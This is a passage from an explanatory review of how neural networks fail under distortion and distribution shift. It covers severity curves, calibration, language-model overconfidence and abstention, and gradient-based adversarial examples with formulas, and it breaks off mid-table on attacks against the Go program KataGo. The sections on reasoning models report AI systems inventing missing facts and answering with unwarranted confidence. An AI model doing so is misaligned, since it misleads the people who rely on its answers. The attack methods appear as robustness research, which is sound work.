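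A single curve can also contain both patterns. Levene and Harris plot error against noise as S-shaped curves and mark the "knee", the point where the curve bends most sharply before its steepest part. For MNIST digits, the knee lies at a noise level of 0.19 when every pixel receives noise and at 0.33 when each pixel has a one-in-four chance of receiving it. Error rises slowly before the knee and steeply just after it, so whether an experimenter reports gradual or abrupt failure depends on which noise levels they test. Error at the knee is already well above the error on noise-free inputs, so the knee isn't a safe limit.

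Reducing a fitted curve to one number for robustness can also mislead. Levene and Harris compared their five datasets by rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 and checking which curve lay lower. This ranked the network that predicts cancer death rates as the most robust, even though its error doubles at a noise level of 0.055, earlier than for any of the other four. The heart disease network's error has still not doubled at a noise level of 1. The rescaling removed the size of the increase in error, which is usually what a network's owner cares about.

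ImageNet-C, with its five levels per corruption, might seem well suited to settle the matter. But its standard score hides the shape of the curve. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich define

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at levels 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at levels 1 to 5),

where AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 that serves as the baseline. Suppose one classifier's accuracy at the five levels is 84, 77, 69, 60 and 50%, and another's is 89, 88, 87, 50 and 26%. The first declines gradually and the second drops steeply after level three, but their error rates both add up to 160, so they receive the same score.

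The benchmark is more useful for tracking progress between networks. ResNet-50's error on corrupted images was about 23% lower than AlexNet's on average, but its increase over clean error was about 5% larger. The improvement therefore came from better overall accuracy, not from a smaller rise in error when images were corrupted. Some larger networks improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101's increase over clean error was about 20% smaller than AlexNet's.

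### Comparisons with people

For human performance on distorted images, Lohn relied on *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018). They distorted ImageNet photographs in twelve ways and asked people to sort them into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks process a picture in a single pass. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments, and there were 82,880 trials in all.

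People and the three networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more accurate on every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the networks' accuracy declined rapidly, while Lohn cited the same study as evidence that people were not always clearly better. Both descriptions are accurate, but the larger margins make it hard to argue that networks of that period degraded as gracefully as people.

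The networks' mistakes also became less evenly spread across categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture a bottle, while people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories. Someone running the network could notice a sudden increase in "bottle" answers even without knowing the correct labels.

Training a network on one distortion let it beat people on that distortion but rarely helped with others. The clearest case involves two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on either one scored close to guessing on the other. Even networks trained on eight distortions scored only 11 to 14% on whichever of these two noises was left out of their training. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on the omitted noise scores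 above 70%. The strength of the noise is therefore a poor predictor of a network's accuracy unless one also knows which noise the network trained on.

### Severity curves for current models

Those experiments used image classifiers, but most severity tests from 2025 and 2026 use vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. The performance curves in these tests range from nearly flat to steep.

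*VisualDeltas* (2026) reports one of the clearest bends, for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL:

| Resolution kept | 7-billion-weight model | 3-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.1% | 59.0% |
| 40% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% | 33.4% | 25.2% |

The larger model's accuracy barely changes until the images have lost more than half their resolution, and then it halves. The decline would steepen even on a logarithmic axis, because successive halvings of resolution from 80% lower accuracy by at most 1.4 points, then 10.1, then 23.1. The smaller model is less accurate throughout and declines more evenly, losing 4.9, 11.7 and 18.9 points over the same halvings. Some of the last drop may occur because the images no longer contain the information needed to answer.

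Other models hardly decline within the tested range. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), an unmodified model answered questions about photographs under blur, noise, compression, overexposure and underexposure. Its accuracy stayed between 55 and 62% at all three severity levels of each distortion, and under overexposure it rose from 56.8 to 60.5% as severity increased. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 diagrams without a mistake when the images were clean, 167 under the stronger of two blurs and 165 at half resolution. These results don't rule out an abrupt drop at higher severity.

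An average can also stay flat while some results get worse and others improve. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* separates questions that a model answered correctly on clean images from those it got wrong. As corruption became more severe, the model's support for the right answer weakened on the questions it had answered correctly and rose slightly on the others. The paper attributes the rise to instability, not to better perception. Users who ask questions the model answers well on clean images could therefore see a larger decline than the average suggests.

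Results on medical images are less reassuring. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 18 kinds of image degradation. Radiologists set two severity levels. The first leaves the features needed for diagnosis intact, and the second makes diagnosis difficult but still possible. Overall accuracy fell as severity rose, which the paper calls "severe accuracy collapse". Missing information cannot explain the whole decline, because a specialist could still answer the questions. But with only clean images and two levels of degradation to compare, the results can't show whether accuracy fell gradually or abruptly.

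Kim and Moon (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, covering 27 open models and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They lowered the resolution in six steps, down to 1/32 of each side, and applied blur, noise, compression and patches at five levels each. They also asked each model to forecast its own losses. For nearly every model, the average loss of the other open models predicted its losses better than its own forecast did. Someone without test data for a new model could therefore roughly estimate its losses from the curves of existing models. This would have failed for counting objects, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed far more accurate than the rest as the number of objects grew.

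### What a severity scale leaves out

All of these curves depend on which distortion levels the researchers chose, and the same level can harm some models much more than others. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to compare models after equal damage. The researchers had to choose the severity separately for every combination of model, benchmark and distortion. They tested four levels and used the lowest one that reduced accuracy by at least 15 points. For some combinations, even the strongest level did not reduce accuracy that much.

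Higher levels of distortion don't always do more damage, either. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 153 of 170 diagrams perfectly under moderate JPEG compression and 160 under much stronger compression. Part of that gap may be chance, since two runs on the same clean images gave 167 and 170. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on upright and steeply rotated digits sometimes did worse at the smallest angles than networks trained on upright digits alone. A small rotation is a mild distortion, but it may still be unfamiliar to a network that has seen only the two extremes.

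Spacing the levels by what people notice doesn't solve the problem either, because steps that look equal to people are unlikely to be equal for a model. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) estimates the smallest distortion that a viewer detects, on a scale of up to 50 for blur and noise. People and GPT-4o both detected blur at about level 1.2, but people detected noise at level 2.2 and GPT-4o at level 7.8. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from a different procedure.

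Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, tried a scale based on the training data itself. They used an image generator to produce realistic pictures, trained classifiers on pictures from one part of its range, and tested them on pictures from further away. For each test picture they found the most similar training picture, and they averaged these distances to measure the shift:

shift = average over test pictures x of ( min over training pictures y of d(x, y) ).

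The loss of accuracy was mostly proportional to this distance, even though the shifted pictures looked much like the originals to people. When they instead trained a classifier on pictures from the generator's whole range, it lost no accuracy. Doubling the number of training pictures from the original part made almost no difference. These results are good evidence that distance from the training data caused the decline. The scale is imperfect because, as Friedman and Chowers point out, two pictures of very similar objects can have very different pixels.

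Experiments with naturally flawed pictures don't need an invented scale of distortion, but they offer less control over other differences between the pictures. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses primary-school problems, some with faded lines and other photocopying faults. Average accuracy fell from 38% on clean problems to about 30% on those with moderate faults, and the best models lost the most accuracy. The paper suggests that the best models rely on fine pixel patterns. A simpler explanation is that the weakest models were already near the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The clean and flawed sets also contained different problems, so the flawed ones may have been harder for other reasons.

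Most step-by-step tests also change one thing at a time, whereas a real camera is exposed to several changes at once. Li and colleagues' low-light photographs are a partial exception, because graininess increases with darkness as it does in a real camera. But the two always increase together, so the test cannot identify failures caused by the combination. Finding those failures takes many more tests. Lohn's design has 100 distorted conditions, and testing every pair of its ten distortions at every combination of levels would add 4,500. Real conditions can combine more than two distortions, as when a lens is wet at night.

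## Whether confidence falls when accuracy does

The experiments with distorted images and speech mainly measured accuracy. Comparing how accuracy and confidence change as inputs move away from the training data shows whether falling confidence gives any warning that the network is failing.

### How the size of the scores sets the confidence

Softmax confidence depends on the gaps between a network's raw scores. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave "toucan" 67%. Multiplying those scores by five raises this to 99%, and dividing them by five lowers it to 40%, not far above the 33% of a blind guess among three labels. The top label is still "toucan" in both cases. Confidence on an unfamiliar input therefore depends on whether the signals inside the network grow or shrink.

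### Inputs scaled far beyond the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these signals can grow without limit. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network follows one linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix and a is a list of fixed offsets. The patterns of active units divide all inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.

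Multiplying an input x by a larger and larger number α, like making a photograph brighter without limit, moves it along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters one it never leaves. The scores there are αVx + a, and the gap between the top two labels grows linearly with α. With two labels, a gap of g gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is 73% for a gap of 1, 99.3% for 5 and 99.995% for 10. For almost every starting input, confidence approaches 100% as α grows.

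The proof assumes that no two rows of V are identical, because two labels with identical rows would keep a constant gap between their scores. Hein and colleagues think identical rows are very unlikely in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number doesn't solve the problem, because the gap still grows with α. Some other designs avoid the problem, such as radial basis function networks. Their scores fade as the input moves away from the training examples, so the probabilities become nearly equal.

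Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until the networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then cut the pixel values back to the valid range, and at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. Networks can therefore be highly confident about noise even when the pixel values are valid, although these images came from a deliberate search for high confidence.

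Without any such search, confidence on unfamiliar pictures was lower:

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | New digits | 99% |
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 82% |
| Digits | Clothing | 65% |
| Digits | Smoothed noise | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 83% |

Both networks choose among ten labels, none of which fits the unfamiliar pictures, so the ideal confidence on those pictures would be about 10%. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give every label equal probability on noise and on the most misleading variations of it. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%, but its confidence on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with different labels, stayed at 76%.

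### Drift toward a constant guess

The lower confidence on unfamiliar pictures may be part of a wider pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), the predictions of networks trained on eight datasets moved toward the best constant guess as inputs became less like the training data. This guess is the output that minimises the average training loss if the same output must be given for every input. For a classifier, it gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which is 10% each if ten labels are equally common.

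Kang and colleagues measured how strange the test inputs were by training a small classifier to tell them from the training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the stranger they considered the test inputs. The drift appeared with sketches of everyday objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new customers. The reviews are weaker evidence because the researchers kept only those that the network had misclassified, and misclassified inputs often receive lower confidence even when they are familiar.

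Kang and colleagues traced the drift to two features of trained networks. Each layer multiplies its incoming signals by a weight matrix and adds bias terms, which are the same for every input. After training, the matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and signals from familiar inputs mostly lie along them. Signals from an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication gives a smaller result. The signal shrinks further at each layer until the bias terms dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

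In the toucan example, suppose the input contributes s × (2, 1, 0) to the scores and the biases are equal. Confidence falls from 67% when s is 1 to 40% when s is 0.2 and 33% when s is 0. The researchers measured the shrinking signals in small networks for digits and CIFAR-10 and in a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Their mathematical account covers only a simplified kind of network.

Adversarial inputs are an exception. When the researchers altered digits to cause errors, the signals became larger than for ordinary digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. They suggest that the alteration aligns the signals more closely with the weights. Another exception was a network that estimated age from photographs. Its outputs drifted toward the constant guess under blur, but not under impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. The noise enlarged the signals and raised the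 estimated ages, perhaps because the network had learned to associate rough texture with wrinkles. An unusual input can therefore raise confidence if it contains more of the features the network responds to.

The two results are compatible because they describe different changes to the input. The gap between scores is roughly proportional to the input's size times its alignment with the weights. Hein and colleagues keep the input's direction fixed and increase its size without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly keep the size within its normal range and make the content stranger, which reduces the alignment. A strange picture with one tenth of the usual alignment has one tenth of the usual gap, and making it ten times as bright would restore the gap. A camera can't brighten a picture that much, but recording a spreadsheet column in grams instead of kilograms makes its values a thousand times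 larger, so Hein and colleagues' theorem matters more for spreadsheet data.

A classifier that drifts toward the constant guess still outputs its most probable label. Kang and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict rewards: 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, guessing scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. This network abstained more often as noise increased. It scored higher on shifted inputs than an ordinary classifier, which had never learned to abstain.

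### Calibration as severity rises

A drop in confidence is an adequate warning only if it keeps pace with the drop in accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as severity increased, for every method they used to estimate confidence.

One of these methods, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a number T, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on familiar data. Dropout switches off random units and averages the results of many runs. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, here ten, that started training from different random weights. When the networks disagree, the average confidence falls, which is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. For example, if five networks give "toucan" 95% and the other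 five give "pelican" 95%, the average confidence is about 50%.

The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, across all 80 combinations of corruption and level.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
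| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did almost as well as an ensemble at the median but much worse at the upper quartile, so a model that is well calibrated under mild corruption may not stay so under severe corruption. Doubling the width of a single network brought no similar gain, which suggests the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the improvement.

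The ranking was different for a network that predicts clicks on advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of its input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, raised the median calibration error from 9.7 points for a single network to 11.3. The error for an ensemble was 10.0.

Artificial corruptions may also be a poor guide to natural shifts. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on natural changes, including new scanners, different tissue stains and new locations. Models first trained on large, general image collections were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Using ensembles also improved calibration. For single models, the best remedy was adding some unrelated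 pictures of textures to the data used to adjust confidence, even when the task was reading medical scans.

But improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. Temperature scaling shows why this can happen. Suppose a classifier with two labels has 95% confidence and 95% accuracy on familiar photographs, but 90% confidence and only 75% accuracy on shifted ones. Dividing its raw scores by two lowers the 90% confidence to exactly 75%, but it also lowers the 95% to 81%, making the classifier underconfident on familiar photographs by 14 points. Roschewitz and colleagues compared familiar data with shifted data rather than increasing the severity of the shift step by step, so their results can't show whether calibration worsens gradually or abruptly.

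### Counting silent failures

Calibration error doesn't directly measure silent failure. A more direct measure is

silent failure rate = share of all outputs that are wrong and have confidence of at least t,

where t is the confidence at which a user would accept an answer without checking it. Suppose noise cuts accuracy to 60%, and t is 80%. Here are three classifiers with the same accuracy:

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | Silent failure rate |
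|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0% |
| 95% | 95% | 35 points | 40% |
| 95% | 65% | 29 points | 0% |

The classifier in the top row is perfectly calibrated, but its user would have to check every answer. The confidence of the classifier in the bottom row separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even though it is badly calibrated.

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, found a case much like the middle row. They trained a network on handwritten digits, then inverted random pixels (black to white and white to black) in 1,000 test images, increasing the number in steps from 0 to 500 of the 784 in each image. Accuracy dropped sharply, but confidence stayed very close to 100%, so almost none of the errors could be detected from it. With half the pixels inverted, an image contains almost no information about the digit, so a well-calibrated network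 would have about 10% confidence.

When Kang and colleagues rotated digits, the outputs instead drifted toward the constant guess. Inverting pixels turns much of the black background white, which increases the total size of the input, much as scaling does. The impulse noise that enlarged the signals in the age network also adds extreme pixel values. These changes to the input could explain the difference, but neither study tested that.

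Confidence can rise on unfamiliar inputs. Lacombe and colleagues trained a network to classify chemical compounds represented as graphs, then gave it random graphs with similar numbers of points and links. Its confidence on the random graphs was near 100%. When a compound's graph was paired with a random graph, the compound's graph received higher confidence only 1.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so a rule that flagged low confidence would have flagged mostly the familiar graphs.

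Networks are also often confident but wrong when none of their labels fits the input. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Language models on unfamiliar and unanswerable questions

A language model can indicate uncertainty through its word probabilities, by stating a percentage, or by declining to answer. Tests of stated percentages give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models assigned more accurate probabilities than the human tester, and probabilities were generally more accurate with larger models and more reasoning. But the model with the most correct answers was not the best calibrated.

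*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found much worse calibration when six leading models were asked to infer an author's age from a piece of writing. The models with the most severe errors reported 73 to 88% confidence. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. This case study covered only one unusual task, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

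Research mathematics is a more demanding test because there are no published solutions for the model to recall. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). They removed 13 that turned out to be already solved, badly worded or unclear. The model put its chance of resolving each of the remaining 87 at 62% on average, but it resolved only nine, or 10%.

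| Forecast | Conjectures | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The forecasts were far too high but still somewhat informative, since a conjecture the model resolved had a 71% chance of having a higher forecast than one it did not. That estimate rests on only nine successes, some of which used related proofs. The way the model chose its problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because asking for forecasts above 50% favours conjectures whose difficulty it has underestimated. After working on the problems, with separate copies of the model checking its proofs, it did not claim to have solved any of the conjectures that remained open.

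Correcting a language model's confidence on one kind of question doesn't always help on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a correction to word probabilities that worked well on familiar data. On different mathematics problems, it did worse than the uncorrected probabilities, much as temperature scaling did on the advertising data. A version that learned its estimates differently transferred better, reducing calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language of the questions changed. In *CALIBER* (2026), models trained to estimate their confidence on mathematics problems also became better calibrated on science and trivia questions, though errors remained.

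Some questions can't be answered with justified confidence. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but leaves out its weight, any specific dose is a guess. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with missing facts, false premises or unknown answers. Abstention ranged from almost all questions in one dataset of unknown answers to almost none in a medical one. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights abstained about equally often.

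Training models to reason made abstention 24% less frequent on average, even in mathematics and science. The models often invented facts that were missing from the questions. They also expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers too strongly and includes few questions with missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch inside reasoning models, whose internal signals distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones even when the models fail to abstain. Instructions describing when to abstain helped models do so without causing many unnecessary refusals.

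The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones appear in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of difficult factual questions by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the test penalises wrong answers but not refusals. When the test launched in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8, and just two others scored above zero, according to Artificial Analysis. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67. The gain is probably larger than these scores suggest, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

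The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and, judging by its net score, about 12% wrongly, so its hallucination rate was more than half. Two Gemini 4 models had rates of only 4%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, though, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The small model LFM3-1.7B had the next lowest rate, at 8%.

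## Searches for the most damaging small change

Tests with random noise usually miss rare failures. If one in a million noisy copies of a photograph gets the wrong label, a tester who tries a thousand copies will almost certainly not find it. A search can find the failure by calculating which pixels to change and in which direction.

### Following the gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a change people hardly notice could make a network misclassify an image. They chose the change that most increased the network's prediction error. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

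Their method required slow calculations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. Training relies on a number called the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. A computer normally calculates how the loss L depends on each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower it. The same procedure can calculate how the loss depends on each pixel value. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L. The "fast gradient sign method" keeps the weights fixed and shifts every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

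x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x)),

where the sign is +1 for a positive slope and −1 for a negative one.

Each shift is tiny, but together they all increase the loss, whereas the effects of random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. On handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily. Such inputs are an exception to the drift toward a constant guess.

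A single large step can miss the worst change, because the slopes shift as the image changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a more effective version with many small steps. In the form that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use, the search starts from a small random change δ and repeats

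δ ← clip( δ + α × sign(∇L(x + δ)) ),

where α is the step size and "clip" pulls back any pixel value that has moved by more than ε. A common limit for small colour photographs is 8 brightness levels out of 255, with steps of 2 levels.

### Worst-case and random changes of equal size

The table compares the two kinds of change for a linear classifier with two labels. The figures are calculated, not measured. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, and each value is between 0 and 1. The images' distances from the boundary between the labels follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

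| Length of change | Accuracy, worst-case change | Accuracy, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 99% |
| 5 | 0% | 97% |
| 20 | 0% | 75% |
| 40 | 0% | 63% |

Worst-case changes eliminate nearly all of the accuracy as their length grows from 0.1 to 0.4, while noise of the same length has almost no effect. Under noise, accuracy declines over lengths about a hundred times greater. On an axis long enough to show that decline, the worst-case curve looks like a vertical drop at the left edge.

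Accuracy also drops early in measurements on real networks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an experiment in which the one-step method caused 63 to 69% error on ImageNet for every change size ε from 2 to 32, so the largest changes did little more damage than the smallest. The one-step method is fast but not thorough, and a better search might have caused errors on photographs that the network still classified correctly.

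### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a search has tried to cause an error using changes within a fixed size limit. It is one point on the worst-case curve, and an upper estimate because a better search may find errors that the first one missed.

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which adds worst-case perturbations to the training examples. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate between 86 and 90%.

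Many other defences failed soon after publication. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers design a defence against known attacks and others then find an attack it does not cover. Some defences made the gradient too small for a search to follow, so searches found fewer errors even though the errors remained.

Researchers now commonly test defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and compare the results on a public ranking called RobustBench. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed its entries:

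| Test images | Limit per pixel value | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered images | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ranking reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The ranking's newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, but *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar 74.97% on CIFAR-10, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100.

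This robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet images. Someone who expects no attacks may therefore be better off without the defence.

Perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study, they estimated that people would also score about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. Part of the shortfall from 100% therefore comes from a flaw in the test. The gap between 75 and 90% is a real weakness in the networks, and they estimated that closing it by scale alone would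 take 25,000 leading AI chips from 2024 about 3,000 years.

### Whether errors in noise predict the nearest failure

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that these nearby failures should be expected. Networks misclassify some images when random noise is added, and in high dimensions even a low error rate in noise implies that a misclassified image lies close to the original.

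Suppose a share μ of a photograph's noisy copies get the wrong label when the noise has standard deviation σ. For a flat boundary, turning round the earlier formula for how often a noisy photograph keeps its label gives the boundary's distance from the photograph:

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, d is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. Moving the nearest error out to just 0.5 would require an error rate of about one in 3.5 million in the same noise. A degradation curve that shows 99% accuracy in noise is therefore no evidence against a failure very close by.

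Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and then used the many-step method to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

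Adding noise with a typical length of 31.4 to a photograph of a panda led the classifier to answer "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search found one fairly close to that, at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The rate of noise errors for one label therefore does not rule out a much closer error with another.

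For images that already contain Gaussian noise, part of the argument holds for any network. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies of a photograph lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the fraction of noisy copies the network misclassifies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This limit applies to an error region of any shape, and is reached when the region's boundary is flat. The theorem does not cover the original photograph, where the evidence comes from experiments.

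Networks that resist small worst-case changes do not always resist random noise. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted such changes but read only 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy under noise but lowered it from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe loss of contrast. Resistance to worst-case changes is therefore a poor guide to how accuracy falls under distortions other than noise.

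Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary test errors with worst-case errors on an artificial visual task whose correct boundary they knew. The test errors tended to lie near that boundary, on images that people also found difficult. The worst-case errors occurred almost everywhere and often looked like obvious mistakes, which counts against treating them as merely difficult examples. But training with Gaussian noise removed about 90% of the worst-case errors, as Ford and colleagues' argument would suggest, and so did restricting the search to images that could occur in the task.

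For ordinary image classifiers in random noise, a smooth average curve and a nearby failure largely reflect the same error region. The error rate under noise measures how much of the space around an image the region fills, and a search measures how close the region is to the image. In the calculated table, one flat boundary produces both curves.

### A losing pattern in superhuman Go

A search can also look for damaging behaviour over a whole game, changing legal moves instead of pixels. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. KataGo combines a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. They trained an opposing program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but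 had no access to its weights, and training it took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary places a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones and captures it. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so the failure is abrupt and KataGo's estimate gives little or no warning of it. A Go expert on the team learned the pattern from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

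KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two more defences. One was nine rounds of alternately training the adversary and KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

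| Program | Positions searched per move | Adversary | Adversary's wins |
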